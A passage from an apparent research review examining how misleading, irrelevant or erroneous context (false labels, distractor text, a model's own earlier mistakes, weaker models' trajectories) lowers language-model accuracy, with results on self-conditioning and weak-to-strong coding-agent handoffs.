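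Probes found both the true and the false rule in the early and middle layers, but the logit lens showed a clear preference between them only in the late layers, which fits the earlier findings. Switching off the attention heads that seemed most responsible had small and uneven effects. Even with the best choice of heads, the relative improvement in accuracy was only 1.9% in Qwen3-4B and 11.1% in Llama-3.2-3B. Switching off random heads slightly lowered accuracy.

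*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested six models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt gave eight examples, all labeled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. Accuracy was 12% or lower, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples had a balanced mix of labels. When Llama-3.2-1B's middle layers were decoded with the logit lens, "dog" ranked above "cat" almost every time, but by layer 14 it never did. Liu concludes that the model computes the right answer and then overrides it.

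The logit-lens result alone seems too weak to support that conclusion. The accuracy measure covered only questions whose answer was "dog", so a layer that gave "dog" for every description would also score 100%. The score also fell with balanced labels, from about 100% in the same middle layers to 49% at the end, so misleading labels don't explain the whole drop. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) also questions whether the middle layers of newer models still suit this kind of early reading, since recent work suggests that these models spread the processing of meaning more evenly across layers.

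Liu's next test challenges the copying account more directly. The examples used five nonsense labels ("foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb"), so there was no single false answer to copy. The models still put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Models seem able to take a list of allowed answers from the examples as well as copy a particular one. Liu sees this as evidence against Bayesian accounts of in-context learning, including the kind behind the source-inference formula. But if every earlier answer is a nonsense word, a good predictor should predict another one, so I don't think the test rules those accounts out.

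In Pythia-1B, switching off the heads that most promoted the false label didn't help, but replacing the outputs of four heads with their outputs from a run with correct labels restored 87.6% of the lost probability. Liu attributes this to other heads taking over when some are switched off. So heads can contribute to an error even if removing them doesn't fix it, and we can't use the 38.9% from GPT-J to predict what removing heads would do in other models.

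One correct example raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it came just before the question, but had no effect at the start of the list. For someone using a model, this may be more useful to know than which heads to switch off. However, these were base models, which had not been trained as assistants. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the usual chat format reduced the effect to 18 percentage points.

### Text that is only irrelevant

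Text can lower a model's accuracy even when it contains no mistakes. In *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues put the sentence "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is". This lowered the model's raw score for "Berlin", even though the added sentence mentions no other capital. They studied this effect in five models with up to 8 billion parameters.

The activations at the word for the subject (here "Germany") still contained about as much related information as before. The trouble seemed to come later, when attention heads gathered information for the answer. Kukreja and colleagues gave each head *h* an intrusion score:

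*s*(*h*) = average of *a*ₕ · max(0, *D*ₕ(question alone) − *D*ₕ(with irrelevant text))

Here, *a*ₕ is the share of the head's attention on the irrelevant text, and *D*ₕ is how strongly the head's output directly supports the right answer. A head therefore scores high if it attends to the irrelevant text and supports the right answer less when that text is present.

The right answer, "Berlin", lost support mainly because these heads passed on less from the question. They also added content related to the distracting words, such as "computers", but that content did little to reduce support for "Berlin" directly. When a model copies a false label, by contrast, a head promotes a specific wrong answer.

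As a control, they restored the outputs that the 20 highest-scoring heads would have had without the irrelevant text, and compared this with restoring other sets of 20 heads. Some of these sets were random, and others matched the chosen heads by layer, by roughly similar intrusion scores or by attention to the added text. With short irrelevant sentences in Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen heads recovered 24.2% of the lost score and the control sets between 1.9% and 7.3%. In a separate comparison with neutral filler of the same length, much of the heads' loss of support for the right answer shrank. Part of the effect may therefore come from adding any text at all. (The next section covers the loss from context length.)

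They also tried a simpler repair that needs no second run. They stopped about ten heads in each model from attending to the context when producing the answer. This recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average across four tasks, two on maths problems and two on questions about documents. Blocking a larger set of 20, which included heads that the models use to read helpful context, recovered only 30.5%.

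The average hides large differences, as these results on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from two passages, show.

| Model | No added text | Four irrelevant paragraphs | With ten heads blocked | Eight irrelevant paragraphs | With ten heads blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 44% | 44% | 18% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B | 72% | 40% | 42% | 24% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 50% | 46% | 22% | 52% |
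| Pythia-6.9B | 42% | 32% | 36% | 18% | 38% |

With eight paragraphs, the repair works well in every model. With four, it has no effect on Llama and makes Qwen slightly worse, although both have lost more than 20 points. Qwen is also an exception in the simpler factual test, where short irrelevant sentences raised its average score for the right answer. So these heads account for some of the harm, but how much depends on the model and the text.

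Kukreja and colleagues also report recovering 97.6% of the loss by replacing the activations at the answer position with those from a run without the irrelevant text. I find this less informative than it sounds, because they made the replacement near the end of the network, where the activations already largely determine the next token. Copying activations from the clean run at that point comes close to copying that run's answer.

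### Three mechanisms and how to tell them apart

A stronger model that reads a weaker one's work could be affected in all three ways. The work may show signs of a weak author, contain a wrong answer that the model copies, or include old logs and abandoned plans that interfere with the current question. Each mechanism would cause different errors and need a different fix.

| Mechanism | Text that should cause harm | Expected errors | Repair to test inside the model |
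|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring a weak author | Poor work, even on unrelated questions | Mistakes typical of weak authors | Shift the activations towards higher skill |
| Copying a wrong answer | A wrong answer or rule that fits the question | The same wrong answer or rule | Correct the outputs of the heads that copy it |
| Interference from irrelevant text | Unrelated text, even if it is correct | Less support for the right answer, sometimes with stray words from the text | Stop certain heads from attending to that text |

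Suppose a model has to answer a physics question after reading ten history answers. If ten wrong history answers worsen its answer more than ten correct ones of the same length and style, copying is an unlikely cause, since none of them answers the physics question. Interference should be similar in both cases, so the difference would suggest that the model inferred something about the author. If the correct history answers also worsen its answer compared with no text, that effect comes from interference or length. An experimenter could test for copying by putting one wrong answer to the physics question among otherwise excellent work and checking whether the model repeats it.

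By this standard, the Codex experiment in the previous section is only suggestive, because Codex could have copied a type of bug without estimating the programmer's overall skill.

A more direct test would repeat Karvonen's experiment in a language model. Researchers would look for a direction in the activations that separates skilled from unskilled work, check whether a weak model's transcript moves the activations along it, and see whether moving them back restores the quality of the answers. The Maia-2 study points out that skill and relevant knowledge are hard to measure in natural language. They might be easier to measure in programming, because the same kind of automatic tests could grade both the code the model reads and the code it writes.

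## Does a model get worse after reading its own mistakes?

A model that works through a long task reads a growing record of its own work. Once that record contains a mistake, the mechanisms from the previous section could make further mistakes more likely, even if no other model wrote any of it. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task so simple that failures almost certainly come from slips rather than a lack of skill.

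### A running total with planted errors

The model gets a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the user names a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the result. If the user names "alarm" (88) and then "coach" (−31), the right answers are 88 and then 57. The model doesn't need to remember any facts or make a plan, because the dictionary stays in its context and the user chooses the words.

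Sinha and colleagues gave this task to Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them write out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right every time. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

The models also made new mistakes more often as a run went on. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake doesn't make every later turn count as wrong. The error rate may have risen because the context grew longer, because it contained more errors, or both.

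Sinha and colleagues separated these causes by replacing the model's earlier answers with a history in the same format whose error rate they set. If the history has no errors, a drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 must come from length. Any further drop at turn 100 when the history contains errors must come from the errors, because the length is the same.

Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even after a perfect history, and it fell further as the error rate in the history rose. Larger models lost less accuracy over long histories. Three with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect after 100 error-free turns, but their accuracy also fell steadily as the history contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning.

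They suggest that the decline comes from the same skill as in-context learning, continuing a text in the most likely way. Larger models are better at that, so we shouldn't expect size to fix the problem. This fits the source-inference account, but the experiment can't confirm it, because a history full of wrong totals might make a model act like a careless author or might just confuse it about the task.

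The researchers wrote the planted errors into the model's side of the conversation, so the model hadn't made them itself. The result should therefore also apply to another model's mistakes in the same position. This is roughly the situation when a model takes over a conversation from another model, which the next section covers.

### What a small drop costs over a long task

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps. Its chance of completing *H* steps without a mistake is *p* multiplied by itself *H* times. To find the longest run that it completes with probability *s*, we set the two equal and take logarithms:

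*p*ᴴ = *s*, so *H* · ln(*p*) = ln(*s*), and *H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

With *s* = 0.5, *H* is about 69 steps when *p* = 0.99 and about 23 when *p* = 0.97. A short test could easily miss this drop of two percentage points in *p*, even though it cuts *H* by two thirds. When *p* is close to 1, *H* is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so tripling the error rate reduces *H* to about a third.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects itself. Self-conditioning breaks the first two assumptions. But if the model starts with a clean context, self-conditioning lowers accuracy only after the first mistake and can't make that mistake come sooner, because the model has no earlier mistakes to read.

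For example, suppose a model is 99% accurate until its first mistake and 97% accurate from then on. Its chance of 100 flawless steps is 37%, the same as if it had stayed at 99%, but the expected number of mistakes in 100 steps rises from 1 to about 1.7. A model that inherits a context with mistakes already in it would start at 97%, and would have about a 50% chance of making a mistake of its own within 23 steps.

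### Why thinking mode helps

Qwen3 models in thinking mode didn't self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same at every error rate, even when all the earlier answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to aim for the right answer rather than the most likely continuation. Or the models may work on each turn more independently because the reasoning from earlier turns is no longer in the context.

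The researchers read some of the models' reasoning and found that it didn't refer back to earlier answers. A model doesn't need those answers in this task, because the dictionary and all the words so far are still in the context.

Writing out reasoning doesn't seem to be enough by itself. When the researchers prompted ordinary Gemma 3 models to think step by step, their accuracy still fell as the history got worse. But those models also had all their earlier reasoning in the context, with errors planted in it, because without it they stopped reasoning altogether. The comparison therefore changes both the training and the history, and leaves both explanations open. A better test would keep the earlier reasoning of a thinking model in its context, errors included. If accuracy still held up, training would be the more likely explanation. (A later section covers misleading text inside the reasoning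 for the current answer.)

Thinking mode may also help less on other tasks. It only partly protected GPT-5.2 from the scripted turns in Camassa and Shiller's tests. And a model extending a long program or proof can't ignore its earlier work as easily as one adding up numbers.

### A wrong value is different from a higher error rate

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) broke a similar task into parts and scored each part separately. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, processed 400 records, one per message. For each record, it had to write how many records it had received so far, copy the record's code and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. Its own answers stayed in the context.

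The counter made no errors in 8,000 steps. Copying and adding got at most slightly worse over time, but the error rate for spotting duplicates rose from 0.0019 per step in the first half to 0.011 in the second. Self-conditioning doesn't seem to explain all of this increase. When Serval counted only steps with no earlier mistake of any kind, the errors still rose from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. These counts are small, but the increase has other plausible causes. By the second half, the model had many more codes to tell apart, and some of the repeats were 150 or 300 steps away from the original.

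Serval then changed a single number in the model's history, making the counter 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When each later message began with a reminder of the true count, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in all 20 runs.

This differs from the effect in the running-total task. The model adds 1 correctly each time, so its error rate hasn't risen, and each step would count as correct under Sinha and colleagues' scoring. The result is wrong only because the starting value was wrong. Either problem can make the final answer wrong, but correcting one number fixes an inherited value and wouldn't undo the influence of fifty earlier mistakes.

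### Agents on realistic tasks

Self-conditioning is harder to measure in realistic work, where people can disagree about whether a step was a mistake. Sinha and colleagues read failed agent runs that other researchers had labeled with the reason for each failure. They looked for agents that kept repeating an earlier mistake, or that misjudged their progress because of what they had already written. They estimated that such cases made up roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 48% on ALFWorld (household chores in a text simulation) and 33% on WebShop (online shopping).

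These rough figures come from a manual reading, and nobody did comparison runs with the early mistake removed. So we can't tell whether an agent repeats a mistake because it read the first one, or because it lacks the ability to do better and would have made the same mistake with a clean context.

Agents also recover from many of their errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) looked at 613 pairs of an earlier and a later error in the same task. Agents recovered from 56.8% of the later errors overall, and from 76.0% when both errors were of the same type, possibly because the context then contained a correction they could reuse. So an error in the context may do less harm if its correction is there too. The planted histories in the running-total task didn't include such corrections.

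Among 727 runs with errors, agents completed the task in 60.0% of those where they recovered from every error, 18.0% of those where they recovered from some, and 20.6% of those where they recovered from none. Partial recovery apparently didn't help. We can't tell how much of the 60.0% is due to recovery, because easier tasks probably make both recovery and completion more likely.

### Losses from length and irrelevant chat

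*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* measured the harm from long contexts by inserting filler between a problem's facts and the question about them. Llama-3.1-8B could recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word from a 30,000-token context, as many as from a short one, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%.

In the strictest version of the test, the researchers blocked the model from attending to the filler, so the only remaining change was the greater distance between the facts and the question. Llama's score on school maths problems fell from 86.1% to 81.8% with 15,000 blocked tokens and to 66.5% with 30,000. Larger commercial models did better in a milder test that used blank spaces as filler. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o's score on the same kind of problem dropped by 7 points from 87.8%, while Gemini 2.0's rose by 6.2 points from 83.2%.

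*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues, 2025) used filler more relevant to weak models' text. In one condition, real conversations between users and three older open models (Vicuna-33B, Llama 2 13B and MPT-30B) came before graduate-level science questions. In another condition, the filler was a series of science exam questions with answers. In both, the instructions came right before the final question. The table shows accuracy with no filler and with about 64,000 tokens of each kind.

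| Model | No filler | Unrelated chat | Science exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 36.5% | 35.2% | 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet | 41.2% | 38.4% | 37.5% |
| Gemini Flash | 47.6% | 42.1% | 47.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 54.5% | 48.1% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.4% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.1% | 39.2% | 40.4% |

Every model scored 1.3 to 6.6 points lower after the chat, and most of the drop had appeared by 16,000 tokens. The two Gemini models lost nothing after exam questions of the same total length, so length alone doesn't explain their drop after chat. But the chat differed from the exam questions in topic, format and authorship. To find out whether it matters that weaker models wrote the replies, someone would have to rerun the test with a stronger model's replies to the same users. The scores also vary by up to 5 points between runs, so the smaller differences in the table mean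 little.

The paper's headline figure is much larger, a relative drop of 73% for Gemini Flash. It comes from a setup where the instructions appeared only at the beginning, before a long series of questions on other subjects. The main problem was that models stopped answering in the required format. Repeating the instructions before the last question recovered most of the loss, so the 73% mostly reflects formatting errors rather than worse reasoning.

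Irrelevant text can also harm one part of a task much more than another. When Serval put an unrelated passage before each record, the previously flawless counter failed in all 20 runs, while copying and adding showed no clear change.

### What happens in real conversations

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* tested whether models need their earlier replies. The researchers took 350 real conversations of 5 to 10 rounds and had four models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answer the users' later messages with either the full history or one of four reduced versions of it. For each message, GPT-5 compared each reduced-history answer with the full-history answer. It picked a winner or declared a tie, first on quality and then on staying on topic.

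| What the model sees besides the current message | Models that matched full history on quality | Models that matched it on staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages and one-sentence summaries of the replies | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the previous message and reply | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the user's messages | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The researchers counted a model as matching if, with less history, it won at least as often or lost by only a small margin. Summaries often did better than the full text. Models given the full text tended to repeat their earlier answers. The median answer was about 25% shorter with summaries.

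Some messages do depend on an earlier reply. In one conversation, a user asked for references and then wrote that the second one wasn't working. A model can't fix that reference without seeing the reply that lists it, but that is the only earlier reply it needs.

These results depend on GPT-5 being a good judge. One of the researchers checked 80 of its decisions and agreed with 74 of them on quality. GPT-5 also read the full history before judging, which might bias it toward answers that build on that history. When it read only the user's messages, answers written without the earlier replies often did about as well as those written with them.

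Despite the paper's title, the earlier replies in the main test came from the original conversations, not from the models being tested. In one of the two collections, users had held those conversations with GPT-4 models, so the replies given to GPT-5.2 were mostly an older model's, and those given to Qwen3-4B may well have been a stronger model's. The researchers also ran a separate test in which each model's own replies went back into its context. Leaving the replies out often made little difference there too.

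The same is true of their figures on context pollution, in which errors, inventions or mannerisms carry over from earlier replies. Claude Haiku 4.5 examined 729 of GPT-5.2's answers in conversations begun with GPT-4 models and found pollution in 104 (14.3%). Of the 150 conversations, 59 had at least one polluted answer. The most common type (39 cases) was sticking to the content or style of an earlier reply when the user had asked for something else. Another 30 cases involved code. For example, a user asked to switch from one plotting method to another, and GPT-5.2 kept a setting that made sense only for the first. In 27 cases, GPT-5.2 repeated a false claim from an earlier reply as true.

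A fairly recent model, reading mostly older models' replies, carried over something bad in about one answer in seven. The researchers then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated filler of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. All 96 cases of the three main types disappeared. This rules out length as the cause only weakly, because a model can't carry over a mistake that is no longer there. The test also doesn't show whether the new answers were better overall.

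### Early guesses

A conversation can also go wrong because the model answers too soon. Philippe Laban and colleagues took problems that fit into a single message and revealed the details over several messages. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* recounts that all 15 models they tested did substantially worse, mainly because the models made assumptions about missing details and attempted a full solution before the user had finished.

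Laban's team has since tested models from GPT-5 onward on six kinds of task, including code, databases and maths. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the loss from giving a model a task in pieces, rather than in one message, has shrunk from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

Only part of this loss comes from the model reading its own early guesses. In the conversation study, models attempted 103 maths problems in this piecemeal form, with each earlier reply replaced by a short placeholder and the user's messages unchanged. Accuracy partly recovered. In some of the failures that this fixed, the model had invented a detail early on and used it in the final answer. In another, it had carried a flawed argument through several rounds and so concluded that the problem was impossible. The remaining loss must have some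 other cause, perhaps the difficulty of combining details from several messages.

### Which remedies work

Changing what the model reads generally works better than telling it to be careful. Sinha and colleagues asked models to check their last total before each new turn, and to recalculate the whole sum if necessary. Gemma 3 models that reasoned step by step did better at first, but the checks filled their context sooner, and their accuracy collapsed earlier. Qwen3 models in thinking mode hardly improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes during the check.

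Gemma 3 12B did much better when the researchers kept only the most recent turns in the context. It could keep going for longer, and the fewer turns they kept, the better it did. But this task is unusually well suited to dropping old turns, because the latest total contains everything the model needs from them. In most real work, deleting old turns would also delete decisions and facts that still matter.

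When a task depends on facts scattered through a long context, a model can first copy them out and then solve the problem in a fresh context containing only that copy. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* found that this raised the score of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 35.5% to 66.7% on maths problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler, close to the 70.6% it scored with no filler. The method depends on the model finding the right facts, and a wrong fact would be copied unchanged.

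Serval tested whether restating the key value is enough to keep a counter correct. With an unrelated passage before every record, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs of 200 steps. Adding the true count before each record prevented every failure, while adding neutral text of the same length still left failures in 19 runs. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs that needed one, only 4 then stayed correct to the end, and in 5 the counter never returned to the true value. The experimenters knew the right count and supplied the reminders. A real system would need another trustworthy record, such as a counter in ordinary software.

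Agents built on small models have a related problem with tool calls: they resend a faulty command right after seeing it fail. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) traces this to the text of the failed command, which stays in the context for the model to copy. Telling the model not to repeat the command didn't help, and neither did an error message that named the correct argument. Replacing the command with an automatic description of what went wrong cut the probability of repeating it by a factor of about half a million, and exact repeats stopped in every model tested.

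It's less clear how a chat system should decide which of its old replies to drop. In the conversation study, a simple trained classifier predicted, for each message, whether GPT-5.2 would answer better with its earlier replies or without them. The resulting system kept over 99% of the performance of always using the full history, with 87% as many tokens, so it saves some money but doesn't improve the answers.

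## Does a strong model do worse when it takes over a weak model's work?

People who use coding agents can start a task on a cheap model and switch to a better one if it gets stuck. Switching models partway through a task is a handoff. A handoff from a weaker to a stronger model is an escalation, and the reverse is a downshift. On coding tasks, strong models usually did worse after an escalation than when they worked alone from the start. Removing the weak model's text but keeping its edits recovered part of the loss. The loss was much smaller on some other kinds of task.

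### Changing models for the last reply

Khraishi and colleagues tested a simple handoff, in which one model writes every reply in a conversation except the last. They tried nine models in every combination, on 200 conversations from each of two tests. In CoQA, a model answers ten questions in a row about a passage and is scored on how much the words of its last answer overlap with a reference answer. In Multi-IF, a user adds requirements over three turns, such as a keyword or a length limit, and the model passes only if it satisfies all of them.

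The effect of a handoff from A to B, written Δ(A→B), is B's average score when it continues from A's replies minus its average score when it continues from its own replies. The table gives some of these effects in percentage points. GPT-5-nano had the lowest score of the nine models on both tests, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the best.

| Model that writes the last reply | Multi-IF score alone | Multi-IF change after GPT-5-nano | Multi-IF change after Claude Sonnet 4.5 | CoQA change after GPT-5-nano |
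|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 33.3% | – | +13.1 | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 43.4% | −1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.5% | −2.5 | +3.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | −1.0 | +2.5 | −2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.9% | +4.5 | +6.6 | −2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.9% | 0.0 | +1.0 | −4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 34.3% | −1.0 | +3.5 | +0.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.9% | −7.6 | +1.5 | +1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.5% | −3.5 | – | −0.8 |

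The largest drop on either test was 7.6 points, when Claude Haiku 4.5 finished GPT-5-nano's conversations on Multi-IF. The largest gain was 13.1 points, when GPT-5-nano finished Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

Another model's text often did no harm, and it sometimes helped. Of the 72 possible handoffs between different models, 16 had a statistically significant effect on CoQA and 18 on Multi-IF (the 95% confidence interval excluded zero), whereas chance alone would produce three or four on each. The effect was an improvement in 9 of the 16 on CoQA and 16 of the 18 on Multi-IF.

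In eight of the nine significant drops, the model that wrote the early replies scored lower than the model that took over (B), although in one case the difference was only 0.2 points. This fits the idea that weaker text does more harm, but the method may exaggerate the pattern because every handoff to B is compared with the same run of B alone. If B did unusually well in that run, it would look stronger than it is and every handoff to it would look worse. An unusually poor run could also explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on Multi-IF after each of the other eight models than after itself.

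Switching the model that wrote the earlier answers had little effect on GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On CoQA, their scores never changed by more than 0.8 points. On Multi-IF, the changes ranged from −4.5 to +3.5 points, but none was significant.

Khraishi and colleagues also split each effect into parts:

Δ(A→B) = *μ* + *α*(A) + *β*(B) + *ε*(A, B)

Here *μ* is the average effect of all 72 handoffs. The prefix influence *α*(A) is how much better or worse than average other models do after A's text, and the suffix susceptibility *β*(B) is how much better or worse than average B does after other models' text. The remainder, *ε*(A, B), is specific to the pair. For pairs left out of the fit, the formula without the remainder predicted about 70% of the variation on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF. It predicted a drop of 4.6 points when Claude Haiku 4.5 took over from GPT-5-nano, so the other 3 points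 of the actual drop are either specific to this pair or noise.

Prefix influence correlated at about 0.6 between the two tests, but suffix susceptibility at only about 0.2. A model whose text helps others in one kind of conversation will therefore tend to help in another, but we can't infer much from one test about how well a model copes with other models' text in general. Both correlations come from just nine models.

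On CoQA, the passage stays in the context, so the last model could always check it. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes assumes the earlier answers are right instead, for example about who "she" refers to. On Multi-IF, a good earlier reply is a draft that already meets most of the requirements, which would explain why weak models gained so much. Khraishi and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

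The experiments also used low reasoning effort for models that had that setting. Since thinking mode prevented self-conditioning in the running-total task, models that reason at length might be less affected. The models only had to write one last reply, which is much easier than taking over a long piece of work.

### Taking over a half-finished coding task

Ganz and colleagues at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, studied the harder case using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub with tests that grade each solution. They paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol.

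In an escalation, the weak model worked for a set number of steps, then the strong model continued in the same files. The researchers tried seven switching points, from the 5th to the 50th percentile of the weak model's step counts on tasks of similar difficulty. For medium tasks, the switch came after 35 to 66 steps for Haiku and 8 to 11 for Luna.

The weak model finishes many easy tasks before the switch, so the researchers compared only tasks where the switch happened, and they scored each model working alone on those same tasks.

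The strong model inherited the weak one's edits every time. Its information about how the weak model had made them varied between four versions, which Ganz and colleagues call interfaces:

- the full trajectory, meaning the record of the weak model's reasoning, commands and results, with no notice that the model had changed
- a summary of the trajectory by the weak model
- a summary by the strong model, which read the full trajectory once and then continued from its own summary
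- no trajectory, only the original task and a note that a previous agent had worked on it and its changes were still in the files

They measured the result as quality recovery, the share of the gap between the two models that the handoff closes:

quality recovery = 100 × (*R*ₕ − *R*ᵥ) / (*R*ₛ − *R*ᵥ)

Here *R*ₕ is the pass rate after the handoff, and *R*ᵥ and *R*ₛ are the pass rates of the weak and strong models working alone. A value of 0 means the pass rate after the handoff equaled the weak model's, and 100 means it equaled the strong model's. For the GPT pair without the trajectory, the calculation is 100 × (79.7 − 58.7) / (83.7 − 58.7) = 100 × 21 / 25 = 84.

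| What the strong model received, besides the files | Claude pass rate | Claude gap recovered | GPT pass rate | GPT gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Weak model alone) | 60.7% | 0% | 58.7% | 0% |
| Full trajectory | 69.2% | 47% | 67.5% | 36% |
| Weak model's summary | 71.8% | 60% | 68.8% | 40% |
| Strong model's summary | 69.6% | 49% | 68.8% | 40% |
| No trajectory | 72.4% | 64% | 79.7% | 84% |
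| (Strong model alone) | 79.2% | 100% | 83.7% | 100% |

The recovery figures are averages over the seven switching points, so they can differ by about a point from figures calculated from the average pass rates.

Neither strong model closed half of the gap when given the full trajectory, which is what a user gets by changing models mid-session. For the Claude pair, continuing cost an average of $1.61 per task because Opus had to process Haiku's long record again at every step. Restarting with Opus would have cost $0.90, including the cost of Haiku's discarded work, and passed 79.2% of the tasks. For the GPT pair, continuing was cheaper than restarting ($0.36 against $0.51) but still much less accurate.

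### How much of the loss comes from the text?

The strong model kept the weak model's edits whether or not it saw the trajectory, so the difference between the two versions measures the effect of seeing the trajectory. Removing the trajectory raised the pass rate by 3.1 points for the Claude pair (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.0) and by 12.2 points for the GPT pair (9.2 to 15.4).

Without the trajectory, Opus's pass rate was still 6.8 points lower than when it worked alone, and Sol's was 4.0 points lower. So the trajectory accounts for about a third of Opus's total loss of 10 points, and about three quarters of Sol's loss of 16. The bad parts of a trajectory may do more harm than these differences suggest, because it also contains useful information, such as which files matter and which tests failed.

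Most of the remaining loss probably comes from the inherited edits. In Li and colleagues' *SWE-Residual*, agents that inherited failed work without a transcript mostly built on it. In the repository runs that failed, they kept 86% to 99% of the earlier agent's lines. Some files needed changes that the earlier agent hadn't made. The new agents changed these files in 40.5% to 47.9% of runs from a clean start but in only 6.7% to 15.0% of runs from inherited work, even though they opened them in 37.6% to 64.0% of the inherited runs. Li and colleagues call this acceptance bias, because the agent decides what remains to be done from the existing work rather than from the user's request.

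The losses in *SWE-Residual* were several times larger than the 4 to 7 points here, partly because it used only failed work that an agent had submitted as finished. Ganz and colleagues instead switched models in the middle of attempts, some of which were going well.

Acceptance bias may also explain why the text harmed Sol. The average step counts imply that Sol took about 7 steps after reading Luna's full trajectory, 8 or 9 after a summary, 15 with no trajectory and 17 when it did the whole task alone. Sol may have accepted from Luna's account that the job was nearly done. Opus took about 27 steps both with and without Haiku's trajectory, so stopping early can't explain why it did worse with the text.

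The summary results suggest that the harm comes mainly from the text's content, such as a wrong diagnosis of the bug, rather than its length or style. The strong model's own summary is much shorter than the trajectory and in its own style, so it should have removed most of the loss if length or style were the main problem. It raised Sol's pass rate by only 1.3 points (−1.4 to 4.0), while removing the text altogether raised it by 12.2. A summary could still pass on a wrong diagnosis, but nobody checked whether the summaries contained such errors.

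The Claude results are harder to explain. Haiku's summary helped Opus by 2.5 points (0.9 to 4.2), about as much as having no text did. The amount of work done before the switch could explain this, because Haiku had worked for 47 steps on average and Luna for only 10. But that alone wouldn't explain why Opus's own summary barely helped (+0.4 points, −1.2 to 1.9).

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) describes a similar problem when a model restarts its own failing attempt at a task. Long summaries of the failed attempt led the new one to follow the same faulty reasoning, so the paper's method carries over the earlier edits but not a summary.

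Another possibility is that the strong model mistakes the weak one's steps for its own, since the full trajectory presents them that way. Ganz and colleagues tested this by adding a message telling Opus that a different model had done the preceding work. Its pass rate rose from 69.3% to 70.5%, compared with 72.1% when they removed the trajectory. Labeling the weak model's work seems to help a little, but the work still influenced Opus.

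The harm also grew the longer the weak model worked before the switch. With the full trajectory, Opus recovered 57% of the gap after early switches (5th to 15th percentile) and 39% after later ones, while Sol's recovery fell from 44% to 30%. Without the trajectory, recovery fell less, from 69% to 60% for Opus and from 87% to 82% for Sol. So the strong model inherits worse edits when the weak model works longer, and reading the trajectory makes the decline steeper.

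### A strong model's trajectory helps a weak one

In the downshift tests, where a strong model started the task and a weak one finished it, the weak model did better after reading the strong model's trajectory. Unfamiliar text is therefore not always harmful.

| What the weak model received, besides the files | Claude pass rate | Claude gap kept | GPT pass rate | GPT gap kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
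| (Weak model alone) | 54.6% | 0% | 63.6% | 0% |
| Full trajectory | 65.6% | 50% | 81.0% | 79% |
| Strong model's summary | 66.8% | 56% | 79.8% | 72% |
| Weak model's summary | 63.7% | 42% | 80.4% | 75% |
| No trajectory | 60.9% | 28% | 75.4% | 53% |
| (Strong model alone) | 75.8% | 100% | 85.8% | 100% |

Removing the trajectory lowered Haiku's pass rate by 4.7 points (interval 2.1 to 7.3) and Luna's by 5.6, and Ganz and colleagues report that Luna's interval also excludes zero. To make up for the missing information, Haiku took 1.6 times as many steps after the handoff as it did with the strong model's summary, and Luna took twice as many.

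Both weak models also did better with only the strong model's edited files, and none of its text, than from scratch. But a strong model's account of its work evidently adds something that the files don't contain. The effect of inherited text therefore depends on which model wrote it and which model reads it, because a weak model gains from reasoning it couldn't have produced, while a strong model could have done most of the weak model's reasoning better itself.

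### Tasks where escalation worked well

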